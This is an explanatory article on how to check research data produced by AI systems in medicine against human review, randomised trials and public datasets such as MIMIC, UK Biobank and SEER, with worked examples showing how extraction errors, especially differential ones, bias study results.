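# Checking data collected by AI in medical research against clinical trials and public datasets

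## What AI systems collect in medical research and what it means to check it

AI-made data are research data that an AI system, instead of a person, extracts, labels, measures or records. For example, a language model processes a doctor's note and enters "diabetes: yes" in a table, or an image-analysis program marks a dangerous plaque on a picture of an artery. Researchers then count cases, compare treatments and publish results from these data as they would from any other data.

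People have done this work for most of the history of clinical research, and mostly they still do. Posta, Figler and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure, Scalable Large Language Model–Based System (CIDER)*, describe manual abstraction, in which trained readers enter facts from patient records into a database, as the predominant method for disease registries and for studies that look back over existing records. They also describe it as costly and prone to variability. An AI system removes most of the labour, but also the reader who might have noticed something odd in a record. The system may also repeat a mistake in every similar record. Because such errors run in the same direction for some kind of patient, record or site, more data do not average them out.

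Checking data collected by AI means comparing them with another source on the same facts, such as a second reading of the records, physicians' judgments in a clinical trial or figures in a public database. How much researchers can learn from the comparison depends on what the AI did and how good the other source is.

### Four kinds of AI-made data

Much of what researchers want to know about patients is recorded only as prose, so they must first extract variables from it. Lymphedema, a chronic swelling caused by poor lymph drainage, is typical. Doctors record the suspected cause, the treatments tried and their effects in their notes, and seldom in the fixed fields of the hospital's database. Fisher, Lakshmi and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a large language model clinical variable extraction pipeline*, used OpenAI's GPT-5 at Stanford to extract 22 variables from the notes of 2,858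 patients.

AI systems also label medical images and signals, such as scans and heart tracings. In *Artificial intelligence-based identification of thin-cap fibroatheromas and clinical outcomes* (2025), Volleberg and colleagues studied 438 heart attack patients whose arteries doctors had imaged from the inside with light. An algorithm searched the images for fatty plaques under thin caps, which are associated with later heart trouble and take experts a long time to identify by eye. An independent core laboratory also labelled the images, according to HealthDay's *Use of AI Can Help Identify Coronary Thin-Cap Fibroatheromas* (2025).

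A third job is to judge outcomes in trials. When a participant in a large trial dies or goes to hospital with chest pain, an adjudication committee usually decides whether the event counts as a heart attack. Its members are physicians who do not know which treatment the patient received. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Adjudicate Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in Clinical Trials* (Marti-Castellote, Badrouchi and colleagues, 2025) describes Auto-MACE, a system that does this with a language model. A second model attaches a confidence level to each decision so that physicians can review the doubtful ones. The researchers tested the system on a trial of two heart drugs in 5,661 patients.

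Finally, some systems gather answers or readings directly from patients. In *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues (2025) had a voice agent interview 30 adults with suspected dementia about roughly thirty topics, such as memory, falls and personality changes, often with a spouse or adult child present. HealthDay's *Voice-Based AI Enables Collection of BP Measurements at Home* (2025) describes a simpler system, a voice agent that telephoned 2,000 patients to collect only their blood pressure. Medical Dialogues' *AI helped older adults report accurate blood pressure readings at home* notes that the study had no control group or human callers for comparison.

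When an AI system processes a note, a scan or a trial file, a person can check its work against the original, but when it collects data directly in an interview, it produces the first record. Seven of the 30 dementia interviews ended early because the agent misinterpreted something in the conversation as a request to stop. Those records lack answers to any questions the agent had not yet asked, and rereading them later cannot recover the missing answers.

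### From a doctor's note to a database cell

The Stanford lymphedema study describes its steps in enough detail to follow one record through them. In an imaginary record from 2024, a doctor writes that a patient's left leg is still swollen and that a pneumatic pump, an inflatable sleeve that squeezes the limb, has helped a little.

An error of source text occurs when an AI system works from the wrong notes or never receives the right ones. Fisher and colleagues searched a hospital's research database for patients with the diagnosis code for lymphedema and found 6,090, who had 2,455,234 notes between them. A plain text search then kept the 149,332 notes that contained the word "lymphedema". If a doctor had written "chronic swelling" instead, this search excluded the note before any AI system was used. Many of the remaining notes contained the word without discussing the condition, because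 hospital software pastes old diagnosis lists into new notes. GPT-5 separated the real discussions from the pasted lists and kept 32,288 notes. Human reviewers found that 16 of 100 notes GPT-5 had kept did not belong, and that three of 100 it had discarded contained useful information.

GPT-5 then wrote a short summary of each remaining note. The reviewers examined 100 of these summaries and found all of them faithful to the notes. Software labeled each summary with the date of its note and joined the summaries together, and GPT-5 condensed the result into one account of the patient's course. Of 50 such accounts, 49 were accurate. The other left out an affected leg, which is a missed mention because the fact was in the source but not in the collected data.

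Dates are a weak point of this step, although Fisher and colleagues report no dating error. Each summary is dated to the day the doctor wrote the note. If our patient's doctor mentions in 2024 an operation from 2019, the true year is kept only if the summary includes it. Most of the study's variables record whether something happened, not when, so a wrong date would do little harm. In a study of what came after the operation, the same error could make the operation appear to come after its effects.

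In the last step, GPT-5 codes the account as table entries, such as "yes" for left leg and "yes" for pneumatic pump. When the prompts contained no worked examples, it applied the wrong definitions of some treatments, and accuracy was only 82% for pneumatic pumps and 78% for compressive wraps, compared with more than 90% for the other variables. Fisher and colleagues reworded the pump prompt and added examples for wraps. In the final check against the original notes, the pump entry was right for 23 of 25 patients and the wrap entry for all 25. They write that any link between the treatments and the patients' progress would have been less reliable if they had not looked at these two variables separately.

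GPT-5 filled in some disease stages, scored from 0 to 3, that the doctors' notes did not state. Doctors seldom record the stage, and only 13 of 100 notes gave it. GPT-5 inferred a stage from descriptions of the limb in nine of the 100 summaries, and the reviewers judged all nine correct. At the final step it added 11 more, three of them wrong, even though the prompt allowed it to answer "unsure". The team kept the additions because so few notes stated a stage. That choice is defensible, but the finished column mixes doctors' stages with the model's inferences, and readers can't tell them apart from the number alone.

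Fisher and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 98% against the original notes, based on 25 patients. A larger check, on 50 patients, compared the cells with GPT-5's own intermediate summaries. The reviewers were not blinded; they saw the model's answer and marked it wrong if it contradicted the text or left out something relevant. A reviewer who has already seen "pump: yes" will look for a sentence that supports it, and may accept one that she would not have counted on her own. The team chose this method knowingly, partly because independent extraction by hand was not feasible and partly because they wanted to find the model's mistakes rather than prove it equal to a person. The method clearly worked for finding bad prompts, but it estimates the error rate less precisely than 98% suggests, since 23 right out of 25 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 74% and 99%.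 The check also could not detect anything lost in the first text search, because the reviewers' "original notes" were only those containing the word "lymphedema".

### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many errors are false positives and how many are false negatives. To count each kind, researchers compare each AI answer with a reference standard, the best available answer for that record, and sort the results into a two-by-two table. The table below does this for GPT-5's sorting of the 149,332 lymphedema notes. Its inner cells are estimates, scaled up from the reviewers' two samples of 100 notes to the full groups.

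| | Note discusses lymphedema | Note does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 kept the note | about 27,100 | about 5,200 | 32,288 |
| GPT-5 discarded the note | about 3,500 | about 113,500 | 117,044 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the AI finds, here 27,100 of about 30,600 relevant notes, or 89%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unmarked, here 96%. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of marked records that are true cases, here 84%. Overall accuracy is 94%, but a program that marked no notes as relevant would still score 79%.

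The table also shows how much a result can depend on a few records. The estimate of 3,500 lost notes rests on three errors in a sample of 100. A true error rate anywhere from well under 1% to above 8% could produce that count by chance, and across that range sensitivity falls from about 97% to 73%. Precision depends on how common relevant notes are. About one note in five was relevant here. If only one in fifty were relevant, the same filter, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would have a precision of about 29%.

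Faults in the reference standard affect all these measures. In the dementia study, specialists who had not seen the agent's interviews questioned the same patients, and Breithaupt and colleagues compared 25 pairs of transcripts. The specialists' interviews alone would have been a poor standard, because they left far more symptoms undiscussed than the agent's did. So where the two transcripts disagreed, a neurologist and a trained colleague read both and settled on an answer. Sometimes a patient had denied having hallucinations in both interviews but described some when questioned more closely in one of them. Against this combined standard, the agent's sensitivity was 83.5% and its specificity 100%, counting only symptoms that the readers could label clearly as present or absent. The combined standard is better than either interview alone, but it is partly based on the output of the system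 being tested.

### What randomisation protects

In a randomised trial, chance decides which treatment each patient gets. Doctors cannot steer sicker patients towards one drug, so the groups differ only by chance, even in characteristics that nobody measured, and these differences tend to shrink as the trial grows. If one group then does better by more than chance would explain, the treatment is the likely cause. In routine care, doctors often choose treatments for reasons related to how the patient is likely to fare, so a difference in outcomes in patient records may not be due to the treatment. Researchers therefore use trial results as a benchmark for studies built on routine records.

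Random assignment does not ensure that outcomes are measured correctly. A randomised trial can still miss a third of the heart attacks, and if it misses more of them in one group than in the other (a differential error), the results can show a difference between treatments that does not exist.

*Multimodal interactive assistance for inclusive collection of patient-reported outcome measures* (Marquardt, Graf and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at a German rehabilitation clinic. Patients were asked to complete one half of a health questionnaire with an AI speech assistant and the other half without it, in random order. They reported more mental effort with the assistant, by about 8 points on a scale from 0 to 150, and the random order makes tiredness in the second half an unlikely explanation. The team did not measure how accurately the system recognised speech, although they had reason to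 doubt its accuracy. During the trial they replaced the speech recogniser, which coped badly with very short German answers, and added a step in which the assistant repeated doubtful answers for confirmation. The trial is therefore good evidence about effort but provides no evidence about whether patients' spoken answers were recorded correctly.

Randomisation also protects a comparison only while the patients stay in it. Marquardt and colleagues randomised 106 people and analysed 90, and nine of the 16 exclusions were due to technical malfunctions. They had also randomised whether the assistant was a robot, an on-screen figure or a voice alone. The robot group lost nine of its 35 members and the on-screen group two of 34, so the groups analysed were no longer quite the ones that randomisation had produced.

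### Public clinical datasets

A public clinical dataset is a collection of patient-level medical data that outside researchers can obtain, either openly or by applying for access. Three of the best-known datasets differ considerably in what researchers can check against them.

MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) contains de-identified hospital records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, including laboratory values, prescriptions and the text of clinical notes. Anyone who completes a training course and signs a data use agreement can work with it. The notes and the coded fields describe the same patients, so a researcher can run an extraction system on the notes and compare its output with the fields. UK Biobank follows about half a million volunteers, aged 40 to 69 when they joined between 2006 and 2010, and combines questionnaires, blood samples and scans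 with their hospital, cancer and death records. SEER (Surveillance, Epidemiology, and End Results), a programme of the US National Cancer Institute, collects data from regional cancer registries on each tumour's site, stage and first treatment, and on how long the patient survived.

A hospital can seldom match its patients one by one to records in SEER, but it can compare proportions, such as the share of breast cancers that had already spread at diagnosis. A difference might mean that the AI misread the stage or that the hospital treats sicker people.

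### Validating the data and validating a model

In the literature on medical AI, "external validation" usually means testing a prediction model on patients from somewhere else, rather than checking the data. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for predicting mortality and major adverse cardiovascular events*, a systematic review, gives an example from Sau and colleagues, whose model predicts heart disease from an electrocardiogram. For heart failure, the model's C-index was 0.787 on the developers' own patients and 0.768 in UK Biobank. The C-index is roughly the share of pairs of patients in which the model assigned the higher risk to the one who fell ill first, so 0.5 is no better than chance. This kind of test relies on the record of who developed heart failure, and validating the data means checking whether that record is right. A model that learned from faulty labels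 can pass external validation if the new hospital's labels contain the same fault.

The results of the artery study could be misread in the same way. Volleberg and colleagues report that patients with a dangerous plaque according to the AI had later heart trouble at 1.99 times the rate of the other patients (margin of error 1.02 to 3.90). With the core laboratory's labels, this hazard ratio was 1.67 (0.84 to 3.30). The difference doesn't show that the AI identified the plaques more accurately. The margins of error overlap almost entirely, and even a clear gap would have shown only that the AI's labels were the better predictor. An algorithm can predict well by responding to some other sign of disease in the image. To find out whether a given plaque really had a thin cap, someone would have to examine it by a method more reliable than either reading.

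## How errors in AI-made data change a study's result

A medical study's result usually depends on a comparison, such as the share of treated versus untreated patients who had a heart attack. Errors in AI-made data change the result only if they change that comparison, and overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether they will. A real benefit can remain visible despite many random errors, but fewer errors can make an ineffective treatment look beneficial if they fall mainly on one group.

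### Equal error rates in both groups

Suppose an AI system processes the records of a group of patients and marks those who had a heart attack. Call the true risk p. The system finds a share of the real heart attacks equal to its sensitivity, so correctly marked patients make up p × sensitivity of the group. The other patients, a share of 1 − p, had no heart attack, and the system wrongly marks a fraction of them equal to 1 − specificity. The risk that researchers observe is the sum of the two:

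observed risk = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The formula applies to any imperfect label. Ii, Hiro and Nakazuru (2022), in *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*, use it to plan studies of insurance claims, where fixed rules rather than AI identify patients with a disease. In an example from *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, the true prevalence is 10% and the test has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. Among 100 patients, the test finds seven of the ten real cases and wrongly flags nine other patients, so the observed prevalence is 16%.

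Epidemiologists call errors non-differential when sensitivity and specificity are the same in every group that the study compares. Write p₁ for the true risk in the treated group and p₀ for the true risk in the control group. Subtracting one observed risk from the other then gives:

observed difference = (p₁ − p₀) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The last bracket equals 1 for a perfect system and 0 for one that marks patients at random. Any value in between shrinks the difference but does not change its direction.

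Take a trial in which 10% of control patients and 7% of treated patients have a heart attack, and an AI system with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% in both arms. With 10,000 patients in each arm, the expected counts are:

| | Control arm | Treated arm |
|---|---|---|
| Real heart attacks | 1,000 | 700 |
| Real heart attacks the AI finds | 800 | 560 |
| Patients the AI marks wrongly | 180 | 186 |
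| Heart attacks in the AI-made data | 980 | 746 |

The observed risks are 9.8% and 7.46%, instead of the true 10% and 7%. The difference falls from 3 percentage points to 2.34 (3 × 0.78), and the risk ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.76. A drug that prevents 30% of heart attacks therefore appears to prevent 24%.

The control arm's total is almost right, because the 200 missed heart attacks and the 180 false ones nearly cancel out. Comparing the 9.8% with the rate expected in such patients would therefore not reveal the errors. In the treated arm, the AI misses only 140 heart attacks, because there are fewer to miss, and adds 186 false ones. The errors lower the control arm's total and raise the treated arm's, even though the system works equally well in both.

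False positives do most of the damage to the risk ratio. If the system never marked a patient wrongly, the ratio would stay at exactly 0.70 however many heart attacks it missed, since both totals would fall in the same proportion. For rare outcomes, even a small rate of false positives can swamp the real cases. If the true risks were 1% and 0.7%, the same system would produce a ratio of 0.92, and most of the benefit would disappear from view. Ii and colleagues express this with the positive diagnostic likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), here 0.80 / 0.02 = 40:

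observed ratio = true ratio + (1 − true ratio) / (control risk × (likelihood ratio − 1) + 1)

The second term adds 0.06 to the true ratio of 0.70 when the control risk is 10%, and 0.22 when the control risk is 1%.

How much errors distort a result also depends on how the study expresses it. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* describes a hypothetical trial in which 80% of patients respond to one treatment and 40% to the other. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the difference falls from 40 points to 32 and the response ratio from 2.0 to about 1.8. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of responding instead of the share who respond, falls from 6.0 to 3.9.

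This kind of shrinkage makes a treatment look less effective than it is, which researchers sometimes treat as a safe error, but in a safety study it makes a harmful drug look less harmful. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies* gives an example in which an exposure doubles the risk of an event from 5% to 10%. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the observed relative risk is 1.46 instead of 2.

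### Error rates that differ between the groups

A drug that does nothing can appear to prevent heart attacks if the AI misses more of them in the treated arm. In this example, 10% of patients in each arm have a heart attack, and the AI's specificity is 98% in both arms. Its sensitivity is 80% in the control arm but only 60% in the treated arm. The observed risk among control patients is still 9.8%. Among treated patients it is 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.02, or 7.8%. The risk ratio is about 0.80, so the drug appears to prevent about a fifth of heart attacks.

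Differential errors like this one can push a result in either direction. If the AI instead has the lower sensitivity in the control arm, and the true risks are 10% in the control arm and 7% in the drug arm, the observed risks are 7.8% and 7.46%. A drug that prevents 30% of heart attacks then appears to prevent 4%.

Summary figures do little to reveal error rates that differ between arms. In the trial of the useless drug, 95.2% of the labels are correct, compared with 96.5% in the earlier trial with equal error rates. Validating the labels with both arms pooled would give a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 98%. Researchers who assumed that these figures applied to each arm would conclude that errors had made the observed benefit smaller than the true one.

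An AI's errors can differ between treatment groups even in a randomised trial, because the AI labels the records after patients have joined their groups, and the notes may reveal the treatment. If a language model's training text described a drug as protecting the heart, the model may be less likely to classify doubtful chest pain as a heart attack when the note names that drug. Human assessors have the same weakness. *Scientific Opinion of the PPR Panel on the follow‐up of the findings*, which concerns studies of pesticides, warns that interviewers who know what a person has been exposed to may probe for symptoms differently. An AI system therefore needs the same blinding as an adjudication committee, which means removing drug names and any other clues to the treatment from the text it receives.

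Indirect evidence suggests that wording can sway language models in this way. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) tested how stigmatizing language in clinical notes affects models' treatment decisions. Phrases that cast doubt on the patient's symptoms lowered the quality of those decisions the most, and the effect was much stronger in Qwen and DeepSeek than in GLM. The models were choosing treatments, not extracting data, so the study does not show how often wording would change an extracted fact, but it makes it risky to assume that a model responds only to a note's medical content.

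The treatment can also change what doctors write down. A drug that eases chest pain may lead patients to report fewer symptoms and their doctors to order fewer tests. If one of these patients has a mild heart attack, the record may contain too little for the AI to recognise it. A drug that requires monthly blood tests has the opposite effect, because patients visit the clinic more often and accumulate more notes. The AI then has a different sensitivity in each arm, even though it applies the same rules to every record. Removing drug names from the notes would not correct this.

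In studies without randomisation, errors can bias the result when a characteristic such as age is related to both the errors and the outcome. *Drug exposure misclassification in pharmacoepidemiology* considers a database that misses some patients' use of a drug. In one example, a risk factor doubles the chance of the outcome, and the database captures 90% of drug use among people with the risk factor but only 50% among people without it. People with the risk factor are then overrepresented among the recorded users, so a harmless drug has an apparent relative risk of 1.10. For common anti-inflammatory painkillers, with 75% of use captured in older people and 25% in younger people, the apparent relative risk was 1.18. AI extraction could produce the same pattern if, for example, older patients had longer records that mentioned their drugs more often.

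### Accurate systems with biased results

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a study of a new antibiotic to show how poorly an annotator's accuracy can predict the bias in a study's result. Their 10,000 imaginary patients received either the new drug or a standard one, and an annotator decided from each patient's notes whether an adverse event such as a rash had occurred. The drug's true effect was 1.0 on the log-odds scale, so it multiplied the odds of an adverse event by about 2.7. Yang and Wang then estimated the effect from the labels of three simulated AI annotators.

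| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) | Odds ratio (true value 2.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 | 1.9 |
| Misses 25% of events on the new drug, 1% on the standard drug | 93.6% | 0.37 | 1.4 |
| Misses 3% of events on the new drug, 30% on the standard drug | 93.8% | 1.43 | 4.2 |

The annotator with random errors made more than twice as many mistakes as either of the others, yet its estimate was the closest to the truth. The other two differed by only 0.2 percentage points in accuracy, but one made the drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look much more dangerous. Both had perfect precision because their only mistakes were missed events, so a reviewer who checked every event they marked would have found no errors.

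Yang and Wang also state that, for an estimate to be unbiased, the errors must average zero for every combination of the characteristics under study. In the antibiotic study, false events would have to balance missed events among patients on each drug at each length of hospital stay. Equal error rates alone do not ensure this balance, as the first worked trial showed.

Yang and Wang then tested eight language models on essays from a real randomised trial in education, not medicine. The trial included 5,494 first- and second-grade pupils in 30 American schools, some of whom received lessons designed to build their knowledge of science and social studies. Based on essay scores from trained people, the lessons had an effect size of 0.44 on writing about social studies. Yang and Wang had the models score the same essays with the same rubric, then repeated the original analysis. Every model's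 scores produced a positive and statistically significant effect, but the sizes ranged from 0.19 to 0.35.

The pupils, essays and statistical method were identical in all eight analyses, so the spread in results comes entirely from the scores. Random noise alone doesn't explain it, because then the models that agreed best with the human scorers should have come closest to the human result of 0.44. The model with the highest correlation with the human scores (0.73) gave a fairly small effect, while the model that gave the largest effect had a correlation of 0.65. The human scores may also contain errors, so 0.44 may not be the true effect, but at most one of the eight different estimates can be right.

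The second reanalysis was of a study of Russian television news, which had found that the broadcaster linked officials to good economic news more often than to bad. Labels from two of the eight models led to the opposite conclusion. Both reanalyses show that researchers can change a result by changing the model, even when each model looks acceptable by the usual measures. They don't show how large such differences would be for medical facts, many of which are easier to define than the quality of a child's argument or the credit implied in a news report.

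### Mistakes in code that runs without warnings

AI systems also write the programs that turn raw data into tables for analysis, and a mistake in one of these programs can affect thousands of records at once. Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic coding without the cloud*, tested this use of AI on data from Next Steps, a study that has followed a group of people in England from age 14 to 32. They used open-weight models, which researchers can run on their own computers, because rules on personal data often forbid sending records to an outside company. The models had to write code for 20 tasks that together produced 102 variables, such as ethnicity, income and body mass index. Nixon and colleagues compared the results cell by cell with a dataset that experienced researchers had prepared and independently reviewed.

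The best model, Gemma 4 31B, produced 86% of the variables correctly. Ministral 3 14B, the weakest model that produced usable output, produced 53% correctly. Its scripts ran without warnings and its tables looked plausible, but it had coded some missing values in the income variable as 1 instead of −1, and the analysis apparently treated these as real incomes.

This one mistake changed two findings. Nixon and colleagues calculated how income at age 32 differed between people who were in paid work at 19 and everyone else. In the correct data, the coefficient was −£38.64, with a margin of error that excluded zero. In Ministral's data, it was £10.60, with a margin that included zero, so the estimate changed sign and the association was no longer clear. The income difference by ethnicity was about £54 and uncertain in the correct data, but £165 and apparently clear in Ministral's. Results for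 body mass index barely changed with Ministral's data, because those analyses did not use the faulty variable.

The test shows that such errors can happen but doesn't measure how often they do. Nixon and colleagues chose the weakest model as a contrast, and the data from Gemma 4 31B matched the correct results in all six analyses. No one reviewed the code before it ran, although most researchers using these tools would review it. People also make coding errors. Nixon and colleagues cite an assessment that found them in a quarter of the papers it examined from leading economics and political science journals. However, Ministral's scripts did not stop with an error message, which would have alerted someone to the problem.

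### Why more patients do not help

A confidence interval shows how much a result is likely to vary depending on which patients researchers happen to study. It narrows as the number of patients grows, but it does not account for systematic errors in the labels, which would also occur in another sample.

In the trial of the useless drug, the true risk ratio is 1, but the AI-made data centre on 0.80. With 1,000 patients in each arm, a typical 95% interval would run from about 0.60 to 1.06. This includes the true value, so the researchers would probably report no clear effect. With 10,000 patients in each arm, the interval would run from 0.73 to 0.87, and with 100,000 from 0.77 to 0.82. A larger trial narrows the interval around the wrong value, which makes researchers more confident in a benefit that does not exist. AI makes such large studies cheap, so the problem is likely to grow as more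 researchers use it.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) reports an error of this kind outside medicine. A language model labelled LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, and Farahat used the labels to estimate how much more remote jobs pay. The labels passed a precision check, but the model tended to miss the better-paid remote jobs, so the estimated pay gap was nearly 40% too small. Adding more postings could not remove this bias.

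A precision check would also do poorly in the trial of the useless drug. Among 100 marked records from each arm, a reviewer would expect about 18 false heart attacks in the control arm and 23 in the treated arm, a gap that could easily arise by chance. The problem is in the unmarked records, where the AI has missed 400 heart attacks among treated patients and 200 among controls. To find it, the reviewer would have to check unmarked records in each arm separately.

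### Genetic studies of predicted traits

In genetic research, data predicted by machine learning has led to false findings. A genome-wide association study checks up to millions of points in people's DNA for variants that are more common in those with a particular trait, such as a disease. Most variants have tiny effects, so researchers need very large numbers of participants. They use biobanks, which combine DNA with health records, but these records are often incomplete. In *Prediction-based Inference in Electronic Health Record (EHR)-linked Biobanks*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed groups of participants from All of Us, an American biobank. In those groups, 96% of participants had a white blood cell count on record, but only 26% had a result from a C-reactive protein test, which doctors usually order when they suspect inflammation.

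When a trait has been measured in only some participants, many researchers use a machine-learning model to predict, or impute, the missing values from other information so that they can keep the other participants in the study. They then look for genetic variants associated with the predicted trait. This can produce a false association when a variant affects the prediction but not the trait itself.

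Haemoglobin A1c, a blood measure that rises when blood sugar has been high for some months, is an excellent predictor of diabetes, but it also depends on how long red blood cells live. A genetic variant that lengthens the life of red cells can raise haemoglobin A1c in people with normal blood sugar. A model that relies on this measure will then predict diabetes too often among carriers of the variant. This is a differential error because it affects carriers and non-carriers differently, just as other errors can affect treated and untreated patients differently. A study that uses these predictions will find a false link between the variant and diabetes, and adding participants will make that link look more certain.

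Miao and colleagues showed in *Valid inference for machine learning-assisted genome-wide association studies* (2024) that a common type of algorithm can mistakenly link several genetic variations to a person's risk of type 2 diabetes, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where some of the work took place.

A model's predictions can create false links between genetic variants and a disease, depending on what the model predicts from. In simulations, Mukherjee, McCaw and colleagues (2025), in *Causal considerations can deterimine the utility of machine learning assisted GWAS*, found no excess of false discoveries when the model predicted a disease from its causes. False discoveries could appear when it predicted the disease from its consequences, such as when it predicted diabetes from haemoglobin A1c. They also found that the accuracy of the predictions was a poor guide to their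 value for genetic research, since a model can predict well by capturing the part of a disease that comes from the environment.

One study of Alzheimer's disease defined the trait with a polygenic risk score, which sums the small effects of many genetic variants. It reported 246 separate regions of DNA associated with this trait among 37,784 participants. Uffelmann, Posthuma and Peyrot (2023), in *Genome-wide association studies of polygenic risk score-derived phenotypes*, point out that the largest conventional study of the disease had found 38 regions in more than 1.1 million people, and argue that the approach may inflate false positives. The design is partly circular because variants that go into a score will be associated with it whether or not they affect the disease.

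Researchers still use machine-made disease scores to search for genes. In 2026, *PheCode-guided multi-modal topic modeling of electronic health records improves disease incidence prediction* reported new genetic regions associated with type 2 diabetes and leukaemia in UK Biobank, which an analysis of ordinary yes-or-no diagnoses had missed. A region found only with the score may affect the disease, but yes-or-no diagnoses were too crude to detect the effect. Or it may affect something else that raises the score, such as how often a person receives certain drugs. The study also reports good prediction of future diagnoses, but this does not show which explanation is correct, for the reason Mukherjee and colleagues give.

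Newer methods separate them by using participants whose trait has been both measured and predicted. Miao and colleagues developed one called POP-GWAS. The review *From Foundations to Frontiers* explains that this method estimates each variant's effect on the measured trait and on the predicted trait, then uses the difference to adjust the result. This is a form of the correction that a checked sample makes possible. In a study of bone density at 14 places in the skeleton, POP-GWAS identified 89 new genetic regions, so protecting against false findings does not necessarily reduce the number of discoveries.

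Chen and colleagues used simulations to compare four such methods with the simple approach of filling the gaps with predictions and treating them as real measurements. Even when values were missing by chance, the simple approach found an effect in every run for variables that had none. The researchers designed the simulated predictions to have errors related to these variables, so the result shows how badly the approach can fail, but not how often it fails in practice. All four newer methods kept the false positive rate near the intended 5%.

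The four methods did less well when the gaps in the data were not random. When the chance of a missing value depended on other recorded facts, such as age, only PS-PPI, which modelled this dependence, kept false positives under control throughout. When it depended on the missing value itself, all four methods produced too many false positives in nearly all the scenarios. This is common in medicine, because a doctor who suspects diabetes is more likely to order a haemoglobin A1c test. The patients with a measured value then differ from the rest in the trait under study, and the prediction errors found among them may not match those among everyone else. In some of these scenarios, Chen and colleagues got more trustworthy statistical tests by leaving out the predictions and analysing only the patients with measured values.

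## Comparing AI-made data with human review of the same records

The most common way to check AI-made data is to have people read some of the same records and compare their answers with the AI's. If they also read records in which the AI marked no events, they can find events it missed. How much they find depends on how many records they have time to read and how reliable their own answers are.

### Two readers who have not seen the AI's answer

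Researchers first draw a random sample of records that they did not use to develop the system. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026) used 150 patients to write their prompts and drew 38 others for the test. They had first excluded patients above the 80th and below the 20th percentile, apparently by length of record, so the sample was not fully random. The test therefore reveals little about the longest records, where a fact is easiest to miss.

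The researchers also stop changing the system before the test begins. Otherwise they could adjust it until it did well on the sampled records, and its score would no longer apply to the rest.

Two trained people read each record and fill in the same table as the AI, without seeing the AI's answers or each other's. Showing a reviewer the AI's answer and asking whether it is right takes less time. Three doctors did this for *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a dataset extracted from the discharge summaries in MIMIC. They made 13,744 judgments, and accuracy ranged from 92.2% to 99.8% across the sections of the summaries. But a doctor may accept a reasonable answer that she would not have given unprompted, so the true accuracy could be somewhat lower.

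Where the two readers disagree, a third person or a panel decides, and the settled answers become the reference standard. Flatiron Health, an American company that collects data on cancer patients, has used this method for years. According to *Real-world study of overall survival with palbociclib plus aromatase inhibitor*, the company has about 1,500 abstractors, including cancer nurses and tumour registrars. As a quality check, two of them sometimes process the same patient's records, and an in-house panel resolves any disagreement. The rate of disagreement between people also provides a benchmark for the AI. If two nurses agree on a date in only 85% of records, an AI that agrees with one of them in 84% is doing about as well as a trained person.

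Finally, the researchers calculate sensitivity, specificity and precision for each variable, both overall and within each patient group the study will compare. Pooled figures can hide an error that mainly affects the treated patients, as in the earlier example of the useless drug.

Reviewing records by hand is slow. Clinicians in the bowel disease study took a median of 9.4 minutes to abstract one patient, so two readers who each reviewed 500 patients would need about 157 hours in total. The clinicians and researchers interviewed for *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026) called hand-labelling a subset of patients a major bottleneck. They preferred quick, informal checks that helped them improve their instructions to the model. Such checks are good for finding badly worded instructions, but they don't measure how often the finished data are wrong.

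### Flatiron Health's VALID framework

Flatiron now uses language models for much of the work its abstractors used to do. *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data* (Estevez, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proposed VALID (Validation of Accuracy for LLM/ML-Extracted Information and Data), a set of tests for the resulting data. Estevez and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in 2026.

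Flatiron sells such data, and its customers include drug makers. The drug company Roche bought Flatiron for $2 billion in 2018, according to *Development and Validation of ML-DQA* (2022). Flatiron's own staff designed VALID, apply it and report the results. Cohen, an oncologist at the company, writes in *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?* (2025) that one aim of the framework is to assure clients that the data suit their purposes. His article is open about how a good score can mislead, but the company's interest in good results is still a reason for caution.

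VALID has three parts. First, the company compares the AI's answers for each variable with those of human abstractors. Automated checks then search the data for contradictions and implausible values. Last, researchers run a full analysis, such as survival after a certain drug, on the AI-made data and either repeat it on a human-abstracted dataset or compare the result with an outside standard. A stricter version of this test is to reproduce the published result of a randomised trial. Estevez and colleagues also recommend measuring accuracy separately for each demographic group.

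Cohen explains why accuracy on each variable is not enough. A diagnosis date that is a few days late and a treatment date that is a few days early may both count as close to correct, yet together they can put the treatment before the diagnosis that led to it. Scores for a variable such as "oral treatment" also combine all patients and all drugs, so the AI could do badly on one drug, and weaken a study of that drug, while still scoring well overall.

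For individual variables, Flatiron reports the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

The F1 score is 1 for a perfect system and lies closer to the lower of sensitivity and precision than their ordinary average does. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and a system marks everyone as having it. Its sensitivity is 100% and its precision is 10%, so the ordinary average is 0.55, but F1 is only 0.18. F1 also ignores patients the system correctly left unmarked, who can inflate plain accuracy.

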